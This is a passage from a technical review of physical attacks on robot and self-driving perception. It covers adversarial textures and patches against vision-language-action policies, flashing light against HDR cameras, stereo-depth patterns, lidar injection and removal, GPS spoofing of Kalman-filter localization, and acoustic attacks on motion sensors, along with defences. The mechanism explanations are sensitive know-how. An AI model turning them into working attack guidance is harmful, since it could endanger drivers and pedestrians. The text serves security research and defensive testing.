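w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

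where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer frames. In one example, the relative weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 as the arm reached for the object, 0.90 at the grasp and 0.32 during the transfer. Random weights produced a failure rate of 73.7 percent on OpenVLA, even lower than equal weights did, so a poor choice of frames can weaken the attack.

With the best weights, OpenVLA failed 88.1 percent of its tasks. It failed 24.1 percent with ordinary objects and 31.1 percent when the objects had random noise on their surfaces. Each task had 50 runs. Plain red, green, blue or yellow objects also caused few extra failures.

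Chen and colleagues also optimized textures to produce chosen movements. OpenVLA's actions under attack differed from the chosen ones by 0.018 on average, but this figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement for an unaltered object.

Tex3D makes a separate texture for each task. In August 2026, Dai and colleagues optimized a single texture for all ten tasks in a suite, again using the model's weights. At each update, they sampled frames from different tasks and adjusted the texture to make the model command an upward movement. They tested one texture on a plate and another on a bowl, with 100 simulated runs per setting. The table averages the success rates over both objects and the Spatial and Goal suites.

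| Model | Clean image | Original texture, redrawn | Random texture | Optimized texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82 | 78 | 65.5 | 41.25 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 97.5 | 96.75 | 55.5 |

The redrawn original is an important control because the researchers pasted the rendered object into the camera images during the tests. The total drops were similar, at 40.75 points for OpenVLA and 42.5 for π0.5, but a random texture accounted for 16.5 points of OpenVLA's drop and only 1.25 of π0.5's.

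The texture also gave the attacker more control over π0.5. On Spatial tasks, the bowl texture raised the vertical command by an average of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, and success fell to 40 percent. On OpenVLA, the bowl texture cut success to 25 percent but slightly lowered the vertical command, so the robot failed without making the movement the attacker wanted.

The attack's effect also depended on the target movement. When Dai and colleagues used the plate texture to try to make π0.5 move down, the robot still completed 91 percent of its Spatial tasks, compared with 33 percent when the target was upward. The gripper normally has to move down to reach an object, so a downward push interferes less. A tester who tries only one target movement could easily underestimate the danger.

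### One patch, five policies

*One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) covers five policies. Three are world action models, which use predictions of how the scene will change to help generate actions, and two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, are VLAs. Liu and colleagues optimized their patch on FastWAM, one of the world action models.

FastWAM generates 32 movements at a time. Just before the output layer, it represents them as 32 lists of numbers, called action tokens. The attack runs FastWAM on a clean image and a patched one, with the same instruction, arm posture and starting noise, and compares the tokens. If h contains all the clean tokens and h′ all the patched ones, the two measures of change are

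D_RMS = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

D_cos = 1 − cos φ

where φ is the angle between h and h′. If the patch doubles every value, D_RMS is 1 but D_cos is 0, because the direction has not changed. If it turns h by 90 degrees without changing its length, D_RMS is about 1.41 and D_cos is 1. Liu and colleagues made one patch with each measure.

The final tokens are a good place to attack because little processing remains before the robot's action. A small change Δh in the tokens changes the action by approximately J · Δh, where J describes how the output layer responds to each token value. However, even a large change in the tokens may hardly affect the action if the output layer is insensitive to changes in that direction.

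Each of the 8,000 updates used one scene from each of the ten Long tasks, with the patch under the first object to be moved. The researchers then ran 400 simulated trials per policy and patch. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The rival attacks were also optimized on FastWAM and tested in the same places.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Strongest of four rivals | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
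|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.25 | 36 | 35.25 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92.25 | 56 | 41.75 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86 | 45 | 41.25 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 55.25 | 49.25 | 50 |
| π0 | 93 | 76.25 | 34.75 | 24.25 | 26 |

The optimized patches did much more harm than the random patch on all four policies that the attacker had not used. The advantage over the best rival was clear on LaWAM and π0 but small on FastWAM and Cosmos Policy.

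The patch also worked on new tasks, though less well on Spatial tasks than on Object tasks. Averaged over the five policies, the cosine patch cut success on Object tasks to 17.4 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the random patch. On Spatial tasks, success was 62 percent with the cosine patch and 84 percent with the random patch.

Liu and colleagues also moved the same patch from under the first object to under the second in six two-object tasks, with 60 runs per policy. Only 10 of 300 runs succeeded with the RMS patch and 7 with the cosine patch. Most failures again involved the object above the patch. This pattern was weaker on π0, which handled the first object correctly in only 63 percent of its failures with the RMS patch and 69 percent with the cosine patch.

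The order of the task may explain part of this pattern. A patch that slowly pushes the robot off course would also tend to cause failures at the second object. To separate these explanations, a tester could fix the patch at a spot away from both objects and record where the failures occur.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

The simplest explanation is that related models share a vision encoder. OpenVLA-OFT comes from OpenVLA, so a patch that distorts the encoder's output in one should also distort it in the other. *When Robots Obey the Patch* includes a direct measurement of this similarity. A single linear map from the features of the model used for optimization explained about 65 percent of the variation in the tested model's features. If Δz is the change that a patch causes in the first model's features and Δg the change in the second's, then

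‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Δz‖ − ε

σ_min is the smallest factor by which the linear map can scale a change, and ε is the largest change in the part that the map does not explain. The inequality guarantees transfer only if σ_min is large enough and ε is small. About a third of the variation is unexplained, so ε may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The inequality also applies only to features, and a change in features does not necessarily make the robot fail.

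Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing the same attack on related and unrelated models. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Texture optimized on | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 31.1 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| OpenVLA | 88.1 | 66.7 | 39.7 | 32.1 |
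| OpenVLA-OFT | 73.7 | 76.0 | – | – |
| π0 | 52.5 | 42.7 | 71.8 | 54.8 |
| π0.5 | – | – | 60.6 | 69.3 |

Textures transferred best between related models, as the explanation predicts. But related models also share other features, including much of their training data and design, so the table can't show that the encoder is responsible. OpenVLA and π0 both use versions of an encoder called SigLIP, yet UPA-RFAS had little effect on π0. Starting from the same encoder is evidently not enough for transfer, perhaps because later training changed the encoders. A cleaner test would replace only the encoder.

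How well an attack transfers also depends on how fragile the tested model is. In Dai and colleagues' study, textures made to attack π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26 and 61 percent, but textures made to attack OpenVLA left π0.5 at 92 to 97 percent. OpenVLA was also more sensitive than π0.5 to random textures. An attack may therefore seem to transfer well because the second model tolerates few changes of any kind.

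A patch's effect can also depend on its placement and the model used to optimize it. When Liu and colleagues used UPA-RFAS to optimize a patch on FastWAM and placed it under an object, π0 completed 49 percent of its tasks, compared with 86 percent in the original simulated test. A random patch in the same position cut success to 76.25 percent, so placement explains part of the difference. The five policies in the study had probably learned from similar LIBERO demonstrations, which could have given them a shared weakness despite their different designs.

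### Tests on real robots

Only some of these attacks have measured success rates on hardware.

| Attack | Runs on a real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS | Three tasks, three times each | Every attacked run failed |
| Patch from the first frames | Two tasks, 50 runs with and 50 without the patch | Success fell from 72 to 12 percent and from 58 to 8 percent |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Demonstration on one task | The arm stopped while the patch was in view |
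| Tex3D | 100 runs per task | 66.8 to 67.6 percent of runs failed |
| UniTexture | None | – |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | Printed patches, no success rates in the main paper | Both patches disrupted tasks |

The UPA-RFAS test is mainly qualitative. Its nine failures in nine runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 66 percent, and it has no measured failure rate without the patch. The patch made from the first frames has the best measurements, although they don't include an unoptimized sheet as a control.

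In the *Hidden in Plain Sight* demonstration, a robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when someone put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but repeating the sequence with an ordinary picture would show whether the attack's pattern was necessary. The arm may have recovered easily because stopping left it in a familiar posture. Recovery was much less reliable in Wu and colleagues' simulations, where a patch had moved the arm off course.

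Chen and colleagues 3D-printed their altered objects and compared them with flat patches of the 2024 type. Runs with the flat patches failed 40.8 to 50.8 percent of the time, or 49.8 to 56.6 percent for patches optimized over varied viewing conditions. Runs with the altered textures failed more often, but without the failure rate for ordinary printed objects, we can't tell how many of the failures any of these attacks caused.

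## Spoofing cameras and lidar

A sensor works only if the signal it receives meets certain conditions, and spoofing violates one of them. Some cameras need the light to stay steady across several exposures. Stereo cameras need each point in one image to have a single match in the other, and a lidar needs the light it detects to come from its own laser. An attacker can violate these conditions without the policy's weights, and one attack may affect many policies that use the same sensor.

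### Sound, radio waves and flashing light

A camera's pixels convert light into charge during the exposure, circuits read out the charge, and software turns the readings into a picture. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages.

Many cameras have image stabilization, which measures shaking with a motion sensor and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. An attacker can use sound to vibrate the tiny moving parts in some motion sensors, so that they register movement while the camera is still. The compensation then blurs the picture, which can make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) rate the attacker's control over these errors as only moderate. They add that a false object produced this way reaches the planner only if the car gives its camera more weight than its other sensors.

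The wires and circuits that carry a camera's image can act as antennas, so electromagnetic interference can induce voltages in them that corrupt pixel values or whole rows. The interference tests on Transfuser and Interfuser simulated only the damaged images, so they don't show how easily an attacker could cause such damage.

Flashing light exploits the way cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas. Many take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. Suppose the brightness at one point in the scene is E. An exposure that lasts T_b then collects an amount of light X_b = E · T_b, and software can recover E by dividing X_b by T_b. A steady lamp adds light in proportion to T_b, so it raises the estimates from all exposures equally and the picture becomes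 brighter. A flash adds an amount Q_b that depends on how much of it falls within exposure b:

E_b = (X_b + Q_b) / T_b

If the flash falls within only one exposure, the estimates differ. The merged picture may then be too dark, too bright, or low in contrast, depending on the camera's software.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven cameras in a dimly lit room. They compared the attack with steady light of equal measured brightness and with light that flashed at random intervals. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50 percent of frames were at least 80 percent darker than under steady light, and 25 percent were that much darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, about 34 percent of frames were that much darker in both comparisons. On the other five cameras, 8 percent or less were.

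These rates make the attack look more harmful than it was, because the control pictures were taken under steady added light and were much brighter than pictures taken in the room's own light. In one comparison from the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack. The picture without added light was 84 percent darker than the one under steady light, so it would also have counted as extremely dark. The picture under attack was only about 20 percent darker than the one without added light. Some of the iPhone's frames may have been dark only because they caught no flash.

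The Wyze camera's automatic night mode provides better evidence. The camera turned on its spotlight or infrared light in all 10 trials under attack and in none of the 20 control trials, so it evidently treated the scene as dark while a bright light shone into its lens. A camera that took only single exposures also produced frames at least 50 percent darker than the controls in 27 to 30 percent of cases, so merging exposures doesn't explain every effect.

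The attack depends heavily on darkness. In simulation, the strongest light source darkened a night scene by 80 percent but changed a daytime scene by only 3.5 percent. In tests on the iPhone, the attack lowered median brightness by about 6 units in dim indoor light. In complete darkness, it raised the median by about 60 units, although the simulation had predicted darkening.

Domeke and colleagues also aimed the light at the camera of a parked car running OpenPilot, from three metres directly in front. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under attack, it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50 percent darker than normal in 23 percent of frames, but its median brightness more than tripled. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and never darkened by that much.

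The control had the light switched off, so this test can't separate the effect of flashing from that of any bright light at close range. The researchers say the result doesn't show that object detection, planning or control failed. A moving car would also approach or pass the light, changing the beam's strength and angle.

A camera that merges several exposures into one picture can be protected by first discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the others. Domeke and colleagues simulated 756 night scenes in which a flash corrupted the longest of three exposures. Their program found the bad exposure every time and never discarded a good one, reducing the median brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. However, the attacker always corrupted the same exposure, and the program added 109 milliseconds per picture, longer than three frames of video at 30 frames per second.

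### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the camera calculates distance from this shift:

Z = f · B / d

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses, and d the shift, or disparity, in pixels. Suppose f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, so f · B is 84. A car 20 metres away then has a disparity of 4.2 pixels. The table shows what happens if the camera matches a point on the car with the wrong point in the other image.

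| Matching error (pixels) | Disparity used (pixels) | Calculated distance (m) | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 2.1 | 40 | 20 m too far |
| −1 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 6.3 m too far |
| 0 | 4.2 | 20 | None |
| +1 | 5.2 | 16.2 | 3.8 m too close |
| +6.3 | 10.5 | 8 | 12 m too close |

Making the car appear 20 metres farther away takes a matching error of 2.1 pixels, while making it appear 12 metres closer takes 6.3 pixels. For small matching errors Δd, the error in distance is roughly Z² · Δd / (f · B), so the same matching error causes four times the distance error when the car is twice as far away.

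To find d, a typical program takes a small block of pixels from one image and searches the same row of the other for the most similar block. On a surface with regular stripes, several blocks look almost identical, so the program's choice can depend on small differences in how the pixels sample the stripes and in the calibration that aligns the two images. An attacker who controls the pattern can use these differences to choose the false distance.

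In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. Two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera were also vulnerable. In a real-world driving test, half a second of exposure to the attack pattern triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The attack was also feasible at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA simulator.

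The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause similar errors without an attacker. Tests should therefore include ordinary fences, and a good control for the attack would be a non-repeating pattern with the same colours and contrast.

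Underestimating the distance to an obstacle can cause harm quickly, because even a brief error may make the car brake. An overestimate causes a collision with the obstacle only if it lasts until the car no longer has room to stop, so the half-second result is weak evidence about how easily a pattern could cause such a collision.

The researchers found existing defences ineffective and developed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. If several distances fit almost equally well, the program can discard the result. It still needs a rule for handling that part of the scene, since an unknown distance doesn't mean that the road is clear.

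### False echoes in lidar

The most common type of lidar fires a laser pulse and measures the time t until an echo returns. The distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip there and back. An echo from 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 10 metres. By repeating the measurement in many directions, the lidar builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around it.

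In the first attacks, in 2015, the attacker's device recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back. This delayed the pulses, so a fake object could only appear farther away than the device and in the same direction. Later attackers detected when the lidar fired and predicted its next pulses, so they could time their own to produce points closer to the car.

To create a fake obstacle, a spoofer has to inject points that the car's software recognizes as one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that blindly injected points didn't fool Apollo's perception software, and used optimization to find more effective ones. Spoofers could inject about 10 points in 2017 and about 200 by 2020. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000, enough to draw recognizable cars and people.

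That precision depended on the lidar. Earlier studies of synchronized injection all used the Velodyne VLP-16, introduced in 2016. Among the nine lidars in the 2023 study, it was the only one on which the attacker could produce a chosen shape. Papers that assumed attackers could do this to lidars in general therefore overestimated the threat.

False points can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by comparing each new point cloud with earlier ones, and injected points can make a robot misjudge how it has moved. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that works in many kinds of surroundings, but the attacker must know the lidar's scan pattern in advance.

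Electromagnetic interference can disrupt lidar too. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that interference can affect the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts, even in units that have undergone strict compatibility testing. According to Zhang and colleagues, such an attack can alter the point cloud or switch the lidar off.

### Removing real objects

To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to replace real echoes. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) did this with false echoes that seemed to come from very close to the lidar. The lidar kept only the strongest echo in each direction, and the false echoes were stronger than the pedestrian's. Driving software normally discards points that are too close to the sensor, so it deleted the false points and left a gap where the pedestrian should have appeared.

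A lidar spoofing attack removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent while the vehicle moved at 5 km/h. The resulting collisions were demonstrated only in a driving simulator, assuming ideal conditions for the attack. The attack also reduced detection rates by 43 to 76 percent in three models that combine camera and lidar data, so the camera did not reliably compensate for the missing points.

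High-frequency removal, introduced in the 2023 study, doesn't require such careful timing. The attacker floods the lidar with rapid pulses, so a false pulse is likely to mask each real echo. The points end up at random distances, and the object's shape disappears. In one demonstration, the attack hid five cars.

### What timing randomization and fingerprinting prevent

Newer lidars often vary their firing times. This was meant to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, but it also makes synchronized attacks much harder. If the firing time varies unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds in either direction, an attacker who expects a regular pulse will place false points up to 15 metres too close or too far away. A fake wall becomes a scattered cloud of points, and false echoes meant to appear just in front of the sensor often appear elsewhere.

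*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists nine lidars. The three older models, all from Velodyne, do not randomize their timing, but five of the six newer lidars do. The sixth, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It fires pairs of pulses with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the matching gap, so it should reject a single false pulse.

Randomization does little against high-frequency removal, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. Fingerprinting works better, but two of the attacker's pulses can have the right gap by chance, and a higher pulse rate makes such a match more likely. The attacker can't increase the rate indefinitely, because the laser overheats and its pulses become too weak to mask real echoes.

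Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, got around this limit by attacking only while the lidar scanned the area they wanted to hide, which let the laser cool during the rest of the scan. In a laboratory test on two lidars with fingerprinting, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20 percent of the points in the target area, while this adaptive attack removed 100 percent on one and 96 percent on the other. Outdoors, it hid a parked car from Apollo's detector 98 percent of the time over 15 seconds.

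A third lidar, the Livox Mid-360, also had fingerprinting, but the ordinary flood removed all the points in the target area. A product description that lists fingerprinting is therefore weak evidence of protection. A tester has to measure how many real points survive both a flood and an attack designed to defeat that lidar's fingerprinting.

### Tests on moving vehicles

In their 2025 study, the researchers put a spoofer beside a private road and tracked an approaching car from about 110 metres away. The car had a lidar on its roof, and a person drove it at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood two metres from the lane. They tested the ordinary flood on a Livox Horizon, which randomizes its timing, and the adaptive attack on a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. They made four drives at each speed.

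The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The columns without an attack come from separate drives.

| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Horizon, no attack (%) | Horizon, attacked (%) | AT128, no attack (%) | AT128, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
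| 20–30 | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

During the attack on the Horizon, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 85 percent of cases between 10 and 40 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time in that range. Higher speeds did not make the attack less reliable.

On the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres and had a substantial effect between 30 and 40. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian equally often with and without the attack. In the last ten metres, the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues blame the weaker results at close range mainly on their equipment's failure to pick up the lidar's pulses. But the detector also missed the pedestrian often in normal drives at these distances, so the miss rates under attack alone would greatly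 overstate how often the attack hid the pedestrian.

The table can't show which lidar is safer, because the attacks and the detectors also differed.

As in the stop-sign tests, the distance matters because the car needs room to stop. The researchers give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, and a half-second delay adds about 8 metres. The attack on the Horizon hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car had too little room to stop. With the AT128, detection had returned to its normal rate by about 30 metres, so the car might still have stopped in time, although that normal rate is poor enough that it would be a danger even without the attack.

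In these drives, no software acted on the lidar data. A separate test used a small vehicle driven by Autoware. It stopped seven metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but under the high-frequency removal attack it failed to detect the inflatable and hit it at up to 5 km/h. In another demonstration, the researchers injected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack lasted.

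The Autoware vehicle had an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern. The experiments show separately that an attacker can hide a pedestrian from a newer lidar at 60 km/h, and that missing points can make driving software crash a car at walking speed. No single experiment combined a newer lidar, high speed and software that controlled the car. An attack under those conditions might well be dangerous, but how the software tracks objects and uses its other sensors could change the result.

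### From the sensor to the whole vehicle

Most lidar spoofing studies show effects only on the sensor or the detector. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list eight earlier physical studies, none of which attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software. Only three used a moving target, which either drove at 5 km/h or less or moved alongside the attacker. Their own study is the only one of the nine that demonstrated an effect on a complete driving system. Of the camera attacks described above, the stereo attack triggered emergency braking, while the flashing-light attack changed only the video and what OpenPilot displayed.

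The evidence also covers only particular ways of combining sensors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lidar injection and removal can affect driving only if the false data outweighs the other sensors' data. A camera might still detect a pedestrian whom the lidar has missed, but that helps only if the software acts on that detection.

It is also still hard to inject a false object within five metres of a modern lidar. Zhang and colleagues describe a more feasible attack that injects a moving object farther away. The tracker follows it over several frames, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes. A test that uses only stationary false objects would miss this danger.

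The rates for injection and removal aren't directly comparable, because hiding an object usually takes a longer attack than faking one. A tester should report the longest unbroken period in which the detector missed the object, as well as the average over all frames.

### Limits of the newer countermeasures

Timing randomization offers good protection against injection. *D-SLAMSpoof* calls it a promising defence and says its attack may be less effective against lidars with random timing or pulse signatures. Removal is harder to prevent because the attacker can succeed just by masking the real echoes.

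Manufacturers could use more complex pulse patterns, but each additional pulse adds laser energy, which can endanger people's eyes. Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more pulses avoids this but reduces the lidar's range. A design also has to remain secure when the attacker knows how it works. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip designed for an attacker who may know the structure of the defence but can't predict the random values that the lidar uses for each shot.

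The false points are difficult to remove afterwards. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that a flooded point cloud is almost random and that its false points look statistically the same as real ones. It instead proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the record of how the received light changed over time. This record may still contain a real echo that the lidar would otherwise discard when it chose a single distance.

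Detecting the flood is easier than recovering the scene, because scans rarely contain so many random points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the car could then slow down. That would reduce the risk of hitting a hidden pedestrian, but it would also let an attacker hold up traffic without creating a convincing false object. Adding more lidars may not help much, because manufacturers usually avoid overlapping fields of view, which can cause interference, and an attacker could aim a separate spoofer at each lidar.

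## Spoofing satellite positioning and motion sensors

Many self-driving cars use lidar to find their own position as well as to detect obstacles. They combine it with satellite positioning, such as GPS, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rotation. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) points out that the perception software in highly automated cars only detects obstacles, so a car with a wrong position can leave the road even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

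### How a vehicle combines position readings

Each source has weaknesses. An IMU produces readings frequently, but its small errors add up when software converts acceleration into distance. Satellite signals can bounce off buildings or arrive late because of the atmosphere. Lidar can locate a car by matching each scan to a stored map, but rain, fog or an outdated map makes the match less accurate. Baidu's Apollo driving software receives 200 IMU readings, five lidar positions and one satellite position per second.

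Most systems combine these readings with a Kalman filter. In one dimension, the filter keeps an estimated position x and a variance P, the square of the estimate's standard deviation. It uses the IMU to predict the next position, which increases P. When a position reading z arrives with a stated variance R, the filter calculates

K = P / (P + R)

x_new = x + K · (z − x)

P_new = (1 − K) · P

K is the weight of the new reading. If the errors in the estimate and the reading are independent, the combined estimate has variance (1 − K)² · P + K² · R, which this choice of K minimizes. The weighting is therefore ideal for accidental errors, but it offers little protection against a false reading with a small stated variance.

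Many filters also discard a reading as an outlier if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841

With normally distributed errors, this test rejects about 5 percent of genuine readings.

Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane, at position 0, and a spoofed receiver reports a position to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so R = 0.04. The table shows how the effect depends on the filter's uncertainty before the false reading arrives.

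| | Good lidar match | Poor lidar match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 5 cm | 40 cm |
| P | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Weight of the false reading, K | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Shift caused by a reading 40 cm away | 2.4 cm | 32 cm |
| Farthest reading that passes the outlier test | 40 cm | 88 cm |
| Shift caused by that reading | 2.4 cm | 70 cm |

Uncertainty helps the attacker twice, because the filter gives the false reading more weight and also accepts readings that are farther away.

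Suppose the lidar match recovers and gives the correct position with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. After the false reading in the right-hand column, P has fallen to 0.032. If the estimate is 32 centimetres off, the correct reading passes the test and reduces the error to about 2 centimetres. If it is 70 centimetres off, the test value is 14.2, so the filter discards the correct reading. The steering software then moves the car about 70 centimetres to the left to correct an error that does not exist.

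### When the false position takes over

Shen and colleagues found this effect in Apollo's positioning software, which normally has an average error of about 5 centimetres. They searched for the most harmful false satellite positions over ten-second periods. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, they never shifted the estimate by more than 8 centimetres. On a real four-minute recording, they could shift it by over two metres in 14 percent of the periods. In those periods the error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the lidar positions as outliers. This was much more likely when the lidar match or the filter's own estimate had a high stated uncertainty.

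An attacker outside the car can't read that uncertainty, so the researchers had the attacker apply a constant false offset, watch for the car to drift, and then increase the offset. They tested this attack on six recordings of real drives. They counted it as successful if the position error was large enough to take the car off the road (0.9 metres on local roads and 1.9 on highways) or into the oncoming lane (2.4 and 2.9 metres).

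Given two minutes, the attack succeeded from at least 97 percent of starting points for leaving the road and 91.3 percent for entering the oncoming lane. This success depended on waiting for the car to react. On the Apollo recording, attacks that did not wait took the car off the road from far fewer starting points: 14.1 percent with a constant offset, 10.1 percent with an immediately increasing offset, and 3.7 percent with random offsets.

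These rates use the best of 180 combinations of attack settings for each recording, and the best combination differed each time. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. Those averages are better estimates of how often an attacker who has to choose the settings in advance would succeed.

The attack also succeeded every time against two filters designed for general robotics, but this is weak evidence of its strength. Those filters were already one to two metres off without an attack, and feeding them random false positions took the car off the road in at least 95.9 percent of cases.

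Most tests used fixed recordings. When the researchers added the effect of the car's steering to the Apollo recording, the success rates barely fell, to 97.0 and 93.9 percent. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo software hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The researchers did not test the attack on a real car. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that research on spoofing fused positions has persistently overlooked vehicle dynamics.

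Satellite spoofing also happens outside research. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ship systems in Russia since 2016. These figures don't measure how often spoofing affects cars or drones.

### Sound that imitates movement

The gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones and phones are usually microscopic mechanical devices. An accelerometer measures how far a small mass on a spring moves. A gyroscope keeps a mass vibrating and measures the sideways force that appears when the device turns. Sound at the resonant frequency of either mass can shake it and cause false readings of the kind that can blur a stabilized camera's picture.

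The mass vibrates much faster than the sensor takes readings, which can make the vibration look like a slow movement. Suppose the mass completes 10.01 cycles between readings. Each reading then falls a hundredth of a cycle later in the vibration, so 100 readings trace one slow cycle. If the mass completed exactly ten cycles, every reading would show the same false value. A small change in the sensor's timing can move the count from just above ten to just below, which reverses the direction of the false movement.

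Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, studied whether sound could disable a drone. According to IBTimes UK, they found resonant frequencies in seven of the 15 types of gyroscope they tested. Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air* reports that they attached speakers to drones, and one quickly dropped to the ground when they played the right sound. They estimated that a very loud source could bring down a drone from about 40 metres, but a test with attached speakers doesn't show this directly.

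In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tried to control a sensor's output, not just disrupt it. They played a video with added tones on a Samsung phone, and the phone's accelerometer produced a signal that spelled "WALNUT". Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017) reports that they also added false steps to a Fitbit. Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors* describes a test in which sound disrupted the steering of a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer.

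Controlling a sensor inside a working machine is harder. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) note in *Injected and Delivered* that earlier attacks ignored drift in the sensor's sampling rate, and that few had achieved effective control in real systems. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) observe in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* that an acoustic attack also has to suit the particular sensor, and that cheap plastic shielding can block it. They instead used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the data link between the IMU and the drone's control unit, an attack that does not depend on the type of sensor.

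False motion readings can also mislead a drone through its camera. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) attacked the gimbal, a motorized mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the camera steady. The gimbal compensated for movement that had not happened, and the drone's tracking software switched to another target or lost its target. In simulation, the software switched targets in 75.0 percent of trials and lost the target in 18.6 percent. On a commercial drone, the attack succeeded in 95.5 percent of trials on a bench and in flight. The main version of the attack assumes that someone has attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone, so its success rate may not apply to an attacker on the ground.

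### Learned navigation with a false position

A learned navigation policy often receives the direction of its destination, which software calculates from the estimated position. If a drone's destination is 50 metres straight ahead but its estimated position is 10 metres too far left, the destination appears about 11 degrees to the right. At 20 metres, the same error makes it appear about 27 degrees to the right, so a constant offset becomes more disruptive as the drone approaches.

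Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, attacked a reinforcement-learning policy that avoids obstacles using a depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. In a simulator, they first fed false positions to PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. In about 35 seconds, PX4's position estimate moved roughly 39 metres from the true position without triggering the outlier test. Unlike Apollo, a drone with no lidar map may have no other source of absolute position to correct the error.

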